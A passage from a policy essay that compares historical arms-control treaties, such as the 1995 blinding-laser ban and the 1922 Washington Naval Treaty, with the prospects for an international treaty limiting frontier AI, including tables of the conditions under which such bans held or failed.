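In October 1995, governments adopted a protocol banning laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. The ban restrained work that was already under way. A Chinese arms company was advertising such a weapon at trade fairs, and the US Army was developing a portable laser that could damage eyes as well as optical sensors. The Pentagon cancelled the Army's programme around the time of the ban, and no army is known to have used blinding lasers widely since.

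But governments gave up little. A rifle is more useful than a laser that works only in clear air and that goggles may stop. The protocol still allows lasers that measure distances, guide bombs, dazzle people temporarily or blind an enemy's sensors, even if they sometimes injure eyes, and it doesn't provide for inspections. Campaigners led by the Red Cross had also made the weapon seem repugnant before any army depended on it.

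The phrase "specifically designed" worked in the ban on blinding laser weapons because a weapon has a recognisable purpose. In an AI treaty, the same phrase would miss most dangerous models. For example, nobody designed Mythos Preview only for hacking, and the skills that let it break into networks also help it repair software.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from putting nuclear weapons in orbit, and none is known to have done so. The superpowers had found that missiles on land and in submarines were cheaper, more accurate and easier to control. The Soviet Union did deploy a missile that could send a warhead partway around the Earth, which arguably complied because the warhead would not complete an orbit. In 2024, the United States accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites, which Russia denied. If the accusation is right, a country now sees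 some advantage in breaking the ban, which had not been seriously tested before.

An older ban, on poison gas projectiles, failed in the First World War. In 1899, when hardly any country had such weapons, Germany, France and others agreed not to use projectiles whose only purpose was to spread poisonous gas. In April 1915, with the Western Front deadlocked, German troops at Ypres opened thousands of cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry it to the French lines. German officials could argue that a cylinder was not a projectile, but both sides were soon firing gas shells anyway.

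Early bans therefore seem to last as long as the technology offers little advantage over the alternatives. They are easier to agree on because no industry or army yet relies on what they forbid, as Collingridge's reasoning would predict. But frontier AI already brings its owners large commercial and military gains. A narrower ban, such as one on letting AI control the launch of nuclear weapons, would be much more like the ban on blinding lasers.

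### Limits among rivals at sea

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited something that its members badly wanted. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to stop building new battleships for ten years, with a few exceptions, and to scrap dozens that they had built or begun. The treaty capped each country's total tonnage:

| Country | Battleship limit (tons) | Share of the American limit |
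|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 100% |
| Britain | 525,000 | 100% |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60% |
| France | 175,000 | 33% |
| Italy | 175,000 | 33% |

By then, as Leicht stresses, Britain and the United States both wanted to stop, and the treaty let each do so without falling behind the other. It also needed no inspectors, because battleships took years to build in shipyards that foreign diplomats could watch.

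Countries could hide a ship's weight more easily than the number of ships they had. The treaty limited cruisers, a smaller type of warship, to 10,000 tons each. In 1936, the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* had to dock at Gibraltar for repairs, and British dockyard staff found that it was well over the limit.

Countries also competed in areas the treaty did not restrict. It did not limit the number of cruisers, so the navies began a race to build them, which a second treaty restrained only in 1930. The first treaty also let countries convert some unfinished battleships and battlecruisers into aircraft carriers, whose value was still unproven. Japan converted the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, and both took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. An AI treaty that capped only training compute could similarly push developers towards better algorithms or using more compute when running their models.

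Japan came to resent that the Washington Naval Treaty allowed it less battleship tonnage than Britain or the United States. It gave notice at the end of 1934, and the treaty ended two years later. The treaty had stopped a ruinous battleship race for about 14 years, though critics consider it a failure because it neither prevented the Pacific war nor stopped Japan from preparing for it. A pause of that length in frontier AI would be very valuable to anyone who thinks safety research needs more time.

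### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

The cases differ in how many countries or companies the treaty had to restrain, how easily outsiders could see a violation, whether members had a good substitute for what it restricted, what happened to violators, and whether the main powers feared the same thing.

| Case | Few key actors | Visible activity | Good substitutes | Enforcement | Shared fear | Result |
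|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Yes | Yes, in the atmosphere | Yes | Trade limits | Yes | 99% phase-out |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Partly | Partly | Partly: civilian technology and allies' protection | Inspections and uneven sanctions | Yes | Probably fewer nuclear powers |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No | No | Yes, for nuclear powers | Almost none | Partly | Huge secret violation |
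| Chemical Weapons Convention | Partly | Partly | Yes | Inspections and uneven penalties | Yes | Declared stocks destroyed, some hidden |
| Ban on blinding lasers | Yes | Partly | Yes | None | Partly | No known wide use |
| Washington Naval Treaty | Yes | Yes, for battleships | Partly: other warships | Only the threat of a new race | Mainly of the cost | About 14 years of restraint |
| **Frontier AI** | **Yes, for now** | **Partly** | **Partly** | **None yet** | **Partly** | **No limits agreed** |

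Few actors can build frontier models today, and most of them are in two countries. This favours a treaty more than any other feature of AI, though the advantage will shrink as algorithms improve. Satellites can find the largest data centres but cannot show what they compute, so AI is harder to monitor than battleships but easier than biological weapons.

Substitutes are harder to find for powerful AI models than for coolants. A fridge with a different coolant keeps food just as cold, but a company or country using a weaker AI model may lose a contract or a military advantage. Specialised models and monitored access to stronger ones could replace some of what a country gave up, but probably not all.

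Fear of AI is growing among leading figures in the field, but governments have not shown the same alarm. Finke notes that many of these figures in both the United States and China have signed a statement comparing the risk to that of nuclear war. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible.

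Negotiators have the most control over enforcement. Scher and colleagues propose letting only treaty members own large numbers of AI chips. The success of the ozone treaty's trade limits supports this plan, because a few suppliers make advanced chips, as a few made CFCs. But the plan would put little pressure on a country that could make its own chips, and China is working hard to do so.
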